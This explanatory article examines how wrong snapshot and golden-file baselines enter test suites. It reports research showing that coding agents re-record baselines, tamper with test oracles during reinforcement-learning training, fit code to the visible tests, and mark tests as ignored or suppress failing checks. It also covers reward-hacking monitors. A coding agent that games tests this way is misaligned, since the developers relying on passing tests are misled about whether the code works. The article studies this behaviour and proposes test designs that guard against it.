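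Cruz offers two explanations for the supposedly low rate. Developers may work so carefully that few snapshots go out of date, or they may deal with failures on their own machines before pushing the code. The second explanation covers both a developer who reads the diff and fixes the double discount before pushing, and one who runs `jest -u` without reading anything and pushes a snapshot containing 81.00, since the CI run passes in either case.

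For the same reason, the fact that most workflows in Cruz's data passed at least 80% of the time can't show that the baselines were right. If everyone on a project re-recorded every failing snapshot without reading it, very few snapshot tests would fail on the project's server. Some of the failures that do reach the server occur because somebody forgot to update a snapshot after an intended change, so a low failure rate may partly measure how reliably people remember to run the update command.

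Nobody seems to have measured how many accepted baselines were wrong. Fujita and colleagues name only three earlier studies of snapshot testing: a dataset of projects that use it, the 2023 study of commits, and the review by Cruz and two co-authors of practitioners' writing. By their description, none of the three counted wrong baselines, and their own study didn't either. To count them, a researcher would have to sample past updates and establish what each program should have printed, usually by asking its maintainers.

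An easier method would be to search project histories for baselines that changed and later changed back, as 90.00 would if somebody recorded 81.00 and a colleague later fixed the discount. The search would also find some legitimate changes, such as a discount that the shop introduced and then withdrew. It would miss every wrong baseline that nobody has noticed yet.

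## Why coding agents re-record baselines, and how often

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up some invoice code, the agent accidentally applies the discount twice, and the snapshot test fails. Like a person, the agent can fix the code or re-record the baseline. Coding agents work in a loop in which a language model chooses a command or an edit, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result as text. Re-recording the baseline with `jest -u` takes one turn of that loop, while finding the second discount may take many.

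Researchers have begun to count how often agents change tests and stored outputs. Finding out why is harder, and some of the likely explanations have no direct evidence yet.

### Agents stop when the tests pass

Companies often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team builds such tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The team takes a pull request that solved a problem, separates the solution from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its earlier state. The agent receives a description of the problem and edits the project. A script then runs the tests, and the agent earns a reward if they pass.

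The team points out that this reward depends only on the project's final state. If one agent fixes the discount and another changes what the test expects, both can earn the same reward, and training will then encourage both behaviors.

Re-recording is rewarded in training only if the grading script uses the baseline as the agent left it. If the script restores the original baseline before running the tests, an agent that stored 81.00 gains nothing. One agent in the Qwen Team's records noticed that the tests would fail if it restored the original version of a test file, then wondered whether the grader had changed the tests or was running its own.

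When no reward is involved, agents also stop once their tests pass. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents long series of requests on real Python projects and checked every result with hidden tests. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from another research group. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode) could repair failing tests, but they did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the program's updated behaviour. The agents worked from test failures, so they had little reason to look at a test that passed.

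These experiments support the general claim that agents take a passing run as the sign that they have finished, though none of them was about snapshots. The quickest way to make a snapshot test pass is usually to run the update command.

### Agents often don't know what the output should be

Developers can't simply forbid agents to re-record, because some tasks, such as adding the returning-customer discount, require it.

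Language models learn from public code, which contains many legitimate baseline updates. Few of the public updates described earlier came with a reason, so a model trained on such commits may learn that baselines change when code changes, but not how to tell when a baseline should change. This is conjecture, although it would fit the tendency of REACCEPT's model to assume that tests are obsolete.

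An agent can only use the pricing policy if somebody has written it down where the agent can find it. Task descriptions often leave out this kind of information. The Qwen Team gives examples from the public projects it drew on for training tasks. One description was only the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required the program to support an unrelated operator. Another referred the reader to a private Slack channel. A third was a five-word request for code to delete a dataset, but its test required a misspelled message, so an agent that spelled the message correctly would fail.

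The team chose these as examples of the bad tasks it tries to filter out, so they don't show how common the problem is. Still, the misspelled message is a small example of a wrong baseline, and an agent given only the five-word request couldn't know whether the test or its own output was wrong.

An agent can also lack information about its own earlier work. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that modify a function) stackable. It searched the project's history for earlier expectations, found that the decorators first appeared in the latest commit, and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two tests failed. GPT-5.6 had written that commit itself for an earlier request, but each request started a new conversation, so it had no memory of the old one.

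A human developer who forgets why an output looks the way it does can ask a colleague, but an agent working alone has only the repository and the prompt. The baseline may be its only record of the intended output.

### Untested explanations

Snapshot tools commonly print the update command next to the failed comparison. An agent chooses its next step based on the text it has just received, so it may be more likely to run a command that appears there. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same failures with and without the command in the message.

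Reading long differences also takes agents time and money. If 300 snapshots fail, an agent can re-record them all with one short command, but to examine the differences it must load them into the model's input. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's test-repair agent at Google used an average of 424,149 tokens (word fragments) per run. The team limits each run to 30 minutes and 100 tool uses, and skips changes of more than 1,000 lines.

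Those limits show that size matters to the people who run agents, but not that agents skip differences to save effort. An agent that did skip them would let defects through at the rate calculated earlier for human readers, however well it judged the differences it read.

### Project instructions that approve the update in advance

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. They also follow a project's instructions, including skill files, which each explain how to do one job. The program tfplan2md, which produces Markdown documents, has a skill file called *Update Test Snapshots*. One of the file's rules is "Always allow this script", and the stated reason is that the script changes only snapshot files and no production code.

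The reason is accurate, but it addresses only the risk that the script might damage the program. The snapshot files determine which output the tests accept, so a script that can't touch the invoice code can still make 81.00 the expected total.

The script deletes all the stored snapshots and runs the tests, which fail but write new files. It counts the new files, runs the tests again and reports success if they pass. This second run compares the program's output with its own output from moments earlier. It would detect output that varies between runs, such as a timestamp, but would miss a wrong total that stays the same.

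The same skill file also requires agents to check that the new output is correct before running the script, understand why the snapshots changed, and review the differences before committing them. An agent that followed these instructions would not update a baseline silently. When the script finishes, it also prints the command for viewing the differences, which may encourage a review.

However, the permission applies whether or not the agent has followed the other rules, and the script doesn't check. The rules also forbid agents to update snapshots by copying files by hand, so the only approved method is the script, which always re-records every snapshot. The skill file's example has only six, so reading them all is still manageable.

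tfplan2md is a small project and can't show how common such permissions are. The JupyterGIS plugin and the TypeScript port's instructions also make re-recording a routine step for an agent. An agent that followed the TypeScript instructions only as far as accepting the faulty baseline would leave the bug in place with a passing test.

### Changes to tests during training

The Qwen Team measured how often agents interfere with tests by running an automated review of the commands, edits and test runs in training attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its models. The review sorted suspicious behaviour into seven classes. One class, "test-oracle tampering", covers changes to whatever decides correctness, including tests, assertions, snapshots, golden files and other expected outputs.

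These are the classes closest to re-recording, with one other for comparison:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| All attempts | | 59.99% |

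The 3.69% is an upper limit on how often the review found agents re-recording a baseline, because the class also includes agents that weakened an assertion or marked a test to be skipped. The only case the team describes in detail is even less like re-recording a baseline. An agent working on Django, a Python web framework, acknowledged an instruction about leaving the tests alone, then added a new test file to reproduce the bug. The team counts this as tampering because the file could affect the evaluation if it stayed in the project, but many developers would call it good practice.

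Some related changes may fall into other classes. If an agent raised the screenshot tolerance in a shared configuration file, the change might count under test configuration, which was more than twice as common.

Attempts with oracle tampering passed less often than average, but this doesn't show that tampering lowers the chance of passing. Agents may tamper when they can't solve a task, so the low pass rate may partly reflect harder tasks. The team attributes the low rate to having already made the training environments harder to exploit. The correlation is also very weak, at −0.051.

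Multiplying the two figures in the first row shows that about 1.7% of attempts both changed the oracle and passed. Without a further check, training would reward those attempts. Some were probably legitimate, since solving a real problem can require a new expected output.

The most common behaviour in the table, seen in 30% of attempts, was writing code specialised to the visible tests, for instance by checking for a particular sample input. This is almost the opposite of re-recording, because the baseline can be correct while the program is still wrong. An agent might make the invoice code return 90.00 for the one order in the test and leave the double discount in place for all other orders.

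The Qwen Team later added a monitor that reduced an agent's reward when it detected a shortcut. Across three sets of programming tasks, the share of attempts that passed while using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. However, the patterns the team describes mainly concern agents looking up the original fix, for example by searching for the pull request that contained it, so the result provides little evidence about whether the monitor would reduce baseline updates.

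### Regenerated golden files in pull requests

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that six coding agents submitted to 582 public repositories to try to make software faster. The researchers had data on the files involved for 1,259 of the changes, and 472 of those (37%) also changed tests.

OpenAI's Codex modified existing test files more than the other agents did. Its changes touched 853 test files, 85% of which already existed. Most of the modified files were regenerated golden files in one project, a programming language called Mochi. One Mochi change touched 107 test files.

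Of Codex's 135 pull requests that changed tests, 70 adapted existing tests to new behaviour, and 44 of those 70 were in Mochi. That is a smaller share than Mochi has by file count, but still a majority. The 85% therefore mostly describes how one project uses Codex and is not a good estimate for other projects.

Such updates can be necessary. In one of these pull requests, Codex changed Mochi's virtual machine, which runs Mochi programs, to use separate instructions for whole numbers and decimals. Six golden files listed the instructions that the compiler produced, so `Add` had to become `AddInt` in those files. Keeping the old files would have made the tests fail on correct output.

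The updated golden file showed that the new instructions appeared, but no test measured whether they made anything faster. A mistaken update could look much the same. If Codex's change had used `AddInt` to add two decimal numbers, the golden file would again have shown `Add` replaced by `AddInt`, and a reader would have had to check the numbers being added to see the fault.

When an agent is only trying to make a program faster, how worrying a changed golden file is depends on what the file contains. The program's results should stay the same, so if an agent speeds up invoice code and the stored total changes, something has almost certainly gone wrong. A change to a stored list of internal instructions is much less alarming, because changing the instructions may be how the program becomes faster.

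Maintainers didn't seem to mind adapted tests. They accepted 60% of the pull requests whose only test changes were adaptations and 58% of those with no test changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Without any human comment, projects merged 264 of the Codex pull requests and rejected another 101. In the repositories with the highest merge rates for other agent pull requests (over 91%), 97% of the merged Codex changes had no third-party review. These figures cover all of Codex's performance changes, whether or not they included golden files.

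Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found similar haste in pull requests from 2025. Half of the closed Codex pull requests that touched tests had closed within about a minute of opening, and projects merged 85% of them. For GitHub's Copilot, the median time to close was about 24 hours. A minute is too short to read a long list of baseline changes, but the person who gave Codex the task could have read them before opening the pull request. A quick close and a missing comment are therefore both weak evidence that nobody looked.

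Haque and colleagues also found that the share of agent pull requests touching tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Their count would miss many re-recordings, because they excluded several file types that often hold documentation or data, including `.json`, `.md` and `.txt`. The snapshots in tfplan2md are `.md` files, so a pull request that re-recorded all six and changed no other test file would not count as touching tests. The `testdata/invoice.golden` file from the Go example would not count either, because it doesn't match their naming rules.

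None of these counts shows how many of the regenerated files were wrong.

### Google's agent and the expected values in the log

FlowAgent, the test-repair agent that Ziftci and colleagues built at Google, is explicitly allowed to change expected values. It starts when Google's servers find that some tests fail on a change a developer has prepared. The agent looks for a fix, runs the tests again and, if they pass, offers it to the developer on the code review page.

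Its prompt contains the developer's description of the change, the changed lines and the test errors. The prompt points the agent to differences between expected and actual values in the error log, on the grounds that they "often directly indicate necessary corrections in test expectations or data". It then gives updating expected values as one possible repair.

This advice is sensible for many failures, and the description gives FlowAgent some of the information that agents often lack. The agent would have good reason to store 81.00 if a developer wrote "returning customers now get a second 10% off", but the same update should look suspicious if the description read "tidy up discount code".

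Before releasing FlowAgent, Ziftci and colleagues asked three experienced developers to judge its fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures. The developers considered whether each fix suited the purpose of the change, and judged 131 (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. FlowAgent offers a fix only after the tests have passed with it, so presumably most or all of those 64 passed too. The researchers acknowledge that the developers, who didn't own the code, may have misjudged some fixes.

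The researchers also give examples of bad fixes from everyday use. In one, FlowAgent marked a failing test to be ignored, and in another, it wrapped the check of a bill's total price in code that suppressed the failure. A third test expected exactly two messages, and the developer wanted it to expect three, but FlowAgent changed it to accept any number above two. Like a placeholder in a snapshot, the new check accepts many wrong answers as well as the right one.

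The three examples show that an agent can make tests pass for bad reasons even when given a description of the change. But none of them stores a wrong value outright, and the success rate covers repairs of every kind, so neither shows how often FlowAgent replaces a correct expected value with a wrong one.

A developer still has to accept each fix FlowAgent offers. It offered fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers previewed fixes on 65,069 of these and applied a fix on 28,554, which is 44% of the previewed changes and about 10% of the total. A silent baseline update skips the kind of judgement developers used when they declined fixes. One didn't want to sort a list, and another didn't think a backslash should disappear from the output.

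FlowAgent doesn't handle images or other binary files, so these results don't cover screenshot baselines. It also leaves out changes with more than 100 files, which probably excludes many of the largest snapshot updates.

Ziftci and colleagues are adding an automatic step to reject fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's change. A fix that sets a wrong expected value would be harder to detect this way, because the test would still be there and look much the same as before.

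### Pull requests with and without agents

The largest comparison with human developers suggests that agents are not unusually quick to alter existing tests, despite what the evidence so far might suggest. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 showed signs that a coding agent had taken part. They compared these with the rest within each project, accounting for the size of each change.

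Pull requests involving an agent were less likely to modify existing tests than human ones, with odds 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, depending on the kind of change. If 20% of a project's human pull requests modify tests, about 15% to 16% of those involving an agent would. Pull requests involving an agent were also less likely to delete tests (0.51 to 0.77 times the odds), but more likely to add them (1.50 to 1.58 times the odds).

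This is good evidence that agents don't habitually rewrite tests that get in their way, but it is weaker evidence about snapshots. Milanese and colleagues analysed test methods and the set-up code around them. Re-recording a golden file usually leaves the test method unchanged, so their analysis might miss it.

The figures also cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out any that a reviewer rejected because an agent had changed a test improperly. If the reviewer asked for a correction before merging, the merged version might show no trace of the original edit. The figures therefore describe what projects accepted after people and agents had worked together, which may differ from what agents do when nobody intervenes.

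The comparison also shows that totals across projects can be misleading. Across all projects, the two groups changed test code about equally often, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for pull requests with an agent. Codex's golden files in Mochi are an even clearer example, since that one project supplied most of the modified files.

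The two studies are compatible. Agents could modify test code less often than people do and still frequently re-record golden files in the few projects that keep many of them. Agents also write more new tests, and if some of those are snapshot tests, an agent could record a wrong total in a new test's first baseline without modifying any existing test.

### How often agents break working behaviour

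Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that coding agents often break existing behaviour, so re-recording most failing snapshots could do harm. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each agent worked through a chain on its own, starting each request from the code it had left after the previous one. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

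Across the ten models, in 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model classify the failures to find out why chains first went wrong. For every agent, the most common first failure was a regression, in which the agent completed the request but broke something else. Regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model.

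This figure is the share of failures in the agents' submitted work that were regressions, not the chance that a failing test has found a real fault. It excludes any failure that an agent noticed and repaired before submitting. In about 89% of the regressions that broke an existing test, the test came from the hidden checks on an earlier request, so the agent had never seen it.

The benchmark also gives agents few legitimate reasons to change a baseline, unlike most ordinary projects. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the original developers' code passed every hidden test at every step, so an agent could complete the whole chain without breaking any of those tests.

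The classification was also rough, since two models labelling an earlier set of failures chose the same label only 55% of the time. The broken tests are still solid evidence that agents regularly damage behaviour they weren't asked to change, and a snapshot test that fails after an agent's edit could well be failing because of such damage.

Agents repair more newly failing tests when they are warned of a failure. Without any feedback, agents repaired between 8% and 30% of these tests by the end of the next request. When Cuadron and Gupta told them only that verification had failed and gave them a chance to repair the work, the agents repaired between 28% and 60%. A failing snapshot gives more information than that message because it also shows which output changed, but an agent that re-records the snapshot loses the warning.

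Asking a second agent to check the work may not help much. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models were reviewing whole implementations. A single changed number in a snapshot may be easier to judge, provided the reviewing agent knows what discount the customer should get.

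## What a wrong baseline does to later testing

With 81.00 stored as its baseline, the invoice test passes on the faulty code but can still detect other changes. If someone accidentally adds a third discount, the total drops to 72.90 and the test fails. Whoever investigates will probably remove the third discount and stop there, because the test passes again at 81.00.

Later reviews may not catch the error either, because a diff draws attention to what changed. When a developer adds the currency field and re-records the snapshot, the reviewer sees this:

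```
  {
+   "currency": "EUR",
    "discount": "10%",
    "subtotal": "100.00",
    "total": "81.00",
  }
```

The wrong total is now an unchanged line in the diff. A reviewer could notice that 10% off 100.00 isn't 81.00, but one who checks only the changed lines will approve the change, which is correct, and leave the wrong total in the file.

### When a correct repair fails

Eventually a customer complains, and a developer removes the second discount. The total returns to 90.00 and the test fails:

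```
- 81.00
+ 90.00
```

The code is now correct but the baseline is still wrong, so the test fails with the same output it would give if 81.00 were the correct total and someone had broken the code.

The developer who made the repair knows why the total changed and should re-record the snapshot. Someone with less context could easily get it wrong. For example, a developer might reorganise the discount code and remove the duplicate step without realising that it affected the total. Because they expect no output to change, they follow the usual rule for refactoring, treat the failure as their own mistake and revert the edit, which restores the fault.

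Once the double discount is fixed, the code prints 90.00 and the test fails because its baseline still holds 81.00. A hurried developer who re-records every baseline unread will store the correct total, so the same carelessness that created the wrong baseline can also remove it. If the developer instead assumes that the baseline is right, they will change the code until it prints 81.00 again. Trusting baselines is usually the better habit, but here it restores the bug. If the double discount had reached 60 baselines, the fix would break 60 tests at once, and reverting one line would look like the safe choice.

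A coding agent told to keep the tests passing has the same two options. If its instructions also forbid changing snapshots, a sensible precaution against the original mistake, it can make the test pass only by making the code print 81.00. It could restore the second discount or add a special case for the order in the test. This is a prediction based on how agents work, and no published study seems to have recorded an agent undoing a correct repair this way.

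### How much detection a team can lose

A single wrong baseline hides the faults it contains. A team that re-records after every snapshot failure misses all the faults its snapshot tests would have caught. Fujita and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate of that loss.

They used mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to a program, such as turning a plus into a minus or emptying a piece of text, and then runs the tests. Each altered program is called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails or if the run never finishes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The researchers measured it in 51 projects with all the tests, with only the snapshot tests, and with only the others:

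| Mutants killed | Median share |
|---|---|
| By all tests together | 36.5% |
| By the suite without its snapshot tests | 28.8% |
| By the snapshot tests alone | 22.2% |
| Only by snapshot tests | 9.5% |
| Only by other tests | 9.9% |
| By both kinds | 12.4% |

If a team re-records every failing snapshot, only its other tests can catch faults. Going by the medians, its suite would then catch 288 of every 1,000 artificial faults instead of 365, about a fifth fewer.

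The row for mutants killed only by snapshot tests suggests a larger loss, 95 in 1,000 instead of 77. The figures differ because the difference between two medians isn't always the median of the differences. For example, three projects might score 20%, 36% and 60% with all their tests, and 10%, 35% and 30% without snapshots. The medians, 36% and 30%, are 6 points apart, but the projects lose 10, 1 and 30 points, so the median loss is 10. A team has to measure its own project to know how much it would lose.

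The estimate may also be too high because the researchers counted any test with a snapshot as a snapshot test, even if it also contained ordinary assertions, as their slider example does. Re-recording a snapshot doesn't change the assertions, so a mixed test could still catch some faults afterwards.

Mutants are also artificial, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The mutants most like the invoice fault are those that swap arithmetic operators. Snapshot tests killed a median of 1.5% of these, compared with 31.6% for other tests. If that gap is real, a team that ignored its snapshots would lose little protection against faulty arithmetic. However, the median project had only five such mutants, and the gap was not statistically significant after correction for comparing 16 kinds of mutant.

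A mutation score can't reveal a wrong baseline, either. Mutation testing can begin only when every test passes, so with 81.00 stored, it starts from code that applies the discount twice. If a mutant disabled the second discount, the program would print the correct total of 90.00, but the snapshot test would fail and the mutation score would go up.

### Why coverage doesn't show the loss

Many teams also track code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run during the tests. In the 249 projects where Fujita and colleagues could measure it, median coverage was 86.7%. The invoice test runs the same discount code whether the baseline contains 90.00 or 81.00, so it adds the same amount to coverage. A team could re-record every snapshot after every edit without lowering its coverage.

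Deleting the snapshot tests would usually lower it, since a median of 4.4% of statements ran only in snapshot tests. A team with a coverage target therefore has a reason to keep tests whose failures it ignores. (Subtracting medians would be badly misleading here. The median without snapshot tests was 69.9%, which would suggest a drop of 16.8 points.)

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) states that when language models write the tests, coverage measured on faulty code does not necessarily indicate whether those tests will detect the fault.

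### Tests written from faulty code

A baseline can also be wrong from its first recording if the code already contained the fault. Language models can make a similar error when they write ordinary assertions for existing code, because they may assume the code's current behavior is correct. Researchers have measured this problem with assertions much more closely than they have measured wrong snapshots.

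In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models solve short programming tasks from three public collections. They kept the incorrect solutions that passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation that contained its faulty code and in a new one that contained only the task description.

Tests that the models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did worse when they had seen the code. For every model, average line coverage was above 95% in both conditions and differed between them by no more than about 1.5 points, so coverage would not have shown the problem.

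In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the models both the description and the faulty code. The resulting tests were hardly better than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Putting the pricing policy in an agent's prompt may therefore help less than one would hope if the agent can also see that the code prints 81.00.

These were small exercises with faults that the models had made themselves. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 233 real defects from Java projects, each with a faulty and a repaired version of the code. They had 11 models write tests from each version and ran every test on both:

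| Code shown to the model | Tests that assert the defect | Tests that expose the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most of the remaining tests couldn't distinguish the two versions or failed on both. In one example, a method should have treated two pieces of text with the same letters as equal, however the program stored them. The faulty method treated them as unequal, and the model wrote a test requiring that result.

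Better models may not solve this. Models that wrote a larger share of tests exposing the defect when given repaired code also tended to write a larger share of tests asserting the defective behavior when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code well are more easily misled by it.

Snapshots should do worse than either study suggests, because a snapshot tool only records the code's output, while a language model could work out 90.00 from the discount rule.

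### How long such tests last

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed generated tests through the later history of real projects. They cite the 14% and 25% figures, and Papadakis worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

Researchers took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and put 60,780 small faults into the code around the changes. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, since a team would probably not have merged it. They also discarded faults for which a language model couldn't write a detecting test in eight attempts, because some of those faults might have had no visible effect.

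For each remaining fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass. The researchers then ran the test on the faulty code and on the original, which they treated as correct:

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
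| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The researchers call the tests in the first row "fault-enforcing". Like the snapshot test containing 81.00, they pass while the fault is present and fail when someone fixes it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling a function in the default way raised an error, and the generated test required that error. A reviewer might have wondered why the default call should fail, but nobody had a reason to look at the test while it was passing.

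The table makes the method look better than it would in normal use, because tools of this kind usually keep only tests that pass on the current code and would discard every test in the second row. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas were fault-enforcing.

Charoosaei and colleagues then put the same fault into later versions of each project and reran its fault-enforcing test across up to 49 further pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the 2,480 tests were still fault-enforcing. In nearly all other cases, someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, all because later changes made the faulty code crash.

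The projects' own tests gave limited help. A developer-written test failed on the fault at some later pull request in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. The researchers also simulated projects that accumulated up to 24 faults. At the end, tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, and the projects' own tests had caught at least 14% to 30%. The true share caught could be as high as 34% to 57%, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't attribute those failures to a particular fault.

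These results show that ordinary development rarely gets rid of a fault-enforcing test. We can't tell from them how long a real team would leave one in place, because the researchers reinserted the fault at every step and nobody was trying to fix it. The faults were also artificial, the tests came from one small model, and the percentages are imprecise (the 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8% to 26%).

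The persistence probably applies to snapshots too, although the percentages don't. Developers re-record snapshots more often than they rewrite assertions, but each re-recording stores 81.00 again as long as the code applies the discount twice.

### Documented cases

Public histories that show when a wrong baseline was recorded, discovered and repaired are hard to find. One reason may be that a commit that corrects a baseline can have a message as short as "fix discount", which a search for wrong baselines will miss.

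The closest well-documented case concerns LLVM. Lopes and Regehr's post *Alive2 Part 2* describes running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests. Alive2 ignores the expected output and compares the code before and after an optimisation, trying to prove that the optimisation changed the program's meaning. At the time of the post, it was reporting 95 wrong optimisations in the test suite.

Of these, 25 were wrong only because of undefined values, which LLVM may replace with any number, and with a different number each time the program uses them. Shifting a number's binary digits one place to the left doubles it, so the result is always even. Adding the number to itself looks equivalent, but if the number is undefined, the two uses may take different values and their sum may be odd. A reviewer could reasonably approve an expected output containing that addition even after studying it, so careful reading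 would not have prevented all of these errors.

Lopes and Regehr don't say how many of the tests had the wrong instructions in their expected output and how many left that part of the output unchecked. They also don't say when the wrong outputs were recorded, so it is unclear how long any of them stayed in the tests. LLVM's developers may have recorded some of them deliberately, since they sometimes record a known miscompile before fixing it.

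The discovery and repair are better documented. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) report monitoring the test suite continuously since the summer of 2019. They had filed 47 bug reports, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of the bugs.

Some of the others were hard to fix without slowing compiled programs. For the rest, nobody had settled what the correct output was. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible rules for how one common instruction should treat invalid values, and different parts of the compiler followed different rules. LLVM's developers had to agree on a rule before anyone could say which affected outputs were wrong.

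## Writing snapshots and reviewing their changes so that errors show

A wrong baseline is easiest to catch in the commit that records it. Reviewers are more likely to notice the error if little else changed at the same time and they can tell what the value should be. Developers can help with both when they write the test.

### Small snapshots beside the test

Suppose the invoice test stores the whole web page:

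```
expect(invoicePage(order)).toMatchSnapshot();
```

The baseline now includes the page's menus, footer and styling. It changes whenever any of these do, and a wrong total would be one line among perhaps 200. If the test is about the discount, the developer can store only the total, inside the test:

```
expect(invoice(order).total).toMatchInlineSnapshot(`"90.00"`);
```

A new footer no longer affects this test. If the total changes, the diff shows one changed line, in the same file as the test.

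*Overusing snapshots*, a WordPress guide for people who test its editor, rewrites a real snapshot test. The original test types into a quotation block, presses Enter twice and takes a snapshot, then presses Backspace, types again and takes another. A reader can't tell from the code what either snapshot should contain, and WordPress warns that such tests can confuse even their authors into committing the wrong snapshots. The rewritten test lists the blocks expected at each step, first a quotation containing "1" followed by an empty paragraph, then a quotation containing two paragraphs, "1" and "2". Inline snapshots save the reader from switching files, but WordPress considers them only a partial solution because they still don't explain what the test is for.

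The guide also advises against taking several similar snapshots in one test. If the test is about the difference between them, it should check that difference directly. For example, a test could assert that a discount lowers an invoice's total by 10.00 instead of storing one invoice with the discount and one without.

Seven of the 50 practitioner documents that Cruz reviewed recommend small snapshots. Cruz also classes very large snapshot tests as a test smell, a sign of poor design that makes a test harder to maintain. The largest test in the sample had about 300 lines, nearly all of them an inline snapshot of generated code. Cruz recommends moving such a snapshot into an external file. This tidies the test, but the reviewer has just as much output to read and must open another file. Storing less output does more to help reviewers catch a wrong baseline.

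The other smell that Cruz identifies is branching logic, which appeared in seven of the 380 tests. One test caught an error by hand and then compared its message with a snapshot. Cruz recommends Jest's built-in check instead:

```
expect(() => validateInput("")).toThrowErrorMatchingInlineSnapshot(`"Invalid input"`);
```

A test with branches can also skip the comparison. If the snapshot call is in the branch that handles an error and the code stops raising that error, the test can pass without comparing anything.

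### Names and masks

A test called "invoice 2" gives the reader no help with a changed total. A developer could call it "10% discount brings 100.00 down to 90.00" instead. The update command rewrites the stored value but leaves the name alone, so a careless update would produce this entry:

```
exports[`10% discount brings 100.00 down to 90.00 1`] = `"81.00"`;
```

The test still passes, but anyone who reads the line can see that something is wrong. Only three of the documents in Cruz's review recommend detailed test descriptions. One drawback of such descriptions is that the developer must rename the test when the policy changes, and Jest then treats it as a new one. They also work best with small snapshots, because a diff usually shows only a few lines around each change, and in a long baseline the name may be out of sight.

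Jest's property matchers can mask values that change on every run, such as an invoice's random identifier and issue date. Without them, this test always fails:

```
expect(invoice(order)).toMatchSnapshot();
```

With them, it can pass:

```
expect(invoice(order)).toMatchSnapshot({
  id: expect.any(String),
  issued: expect.any(Date),
});
```

Atomic Object's *Here's How We Used Snapshot Tests for Software with Complex Data* describes a project that converted large records from one format to another. The snapshots were accurate, but their diffs were full of changes unrelated to the behaviour under test, which encourages reviewers to skim.

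The team decided what to mask by asking whether they would want a reviewer to notice if the value changed. The answer is no for a random identifier but surely yes for a payment deadline. If payment is due 30 days after the issue date, masking both dates would hide a mistake in the calculation. The developer can instead give the test a fixed issue date, such as 15 January 2026, so the baseline always contains 14 February as the deadline. Atomic Object's team likewise found that much of the noise came from test data that varied by accident, and removed it by using stable defaults.

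### An assertion that a blanket update can't rewrite

Small snapshots, clear names and sensible masks all depend on somebody reading the result. If a rule must hold, the developer can also write it as an ordinary assertion:

```
test("10% discount brings 100.00 down to 90.00", () => {
  const result = invoice(order);
  expect(Number(result.total)).toBeCloseTo(Number(result.subtotal) * 0.9);
  expect(result).toMatchSnapshot();
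});
```

The third line checks that the total equals the subtotal times 0.9, apart from tiny rounding differences. The accidental double discount makes the total 81.00 instead of 90.00, so the test fails.

Running `jest -u` won't make the test pass, because Jest can replace stored output but can't rewrite the 0.9. The order of the lines also matters, because a failed assertion ends the test before Jest reaches the snapshot, so the baseline keeps its 90.00. If the snapshot came first, Jest would store 81.00 before the assertion failed, and the developer would also have to fix the baseline.

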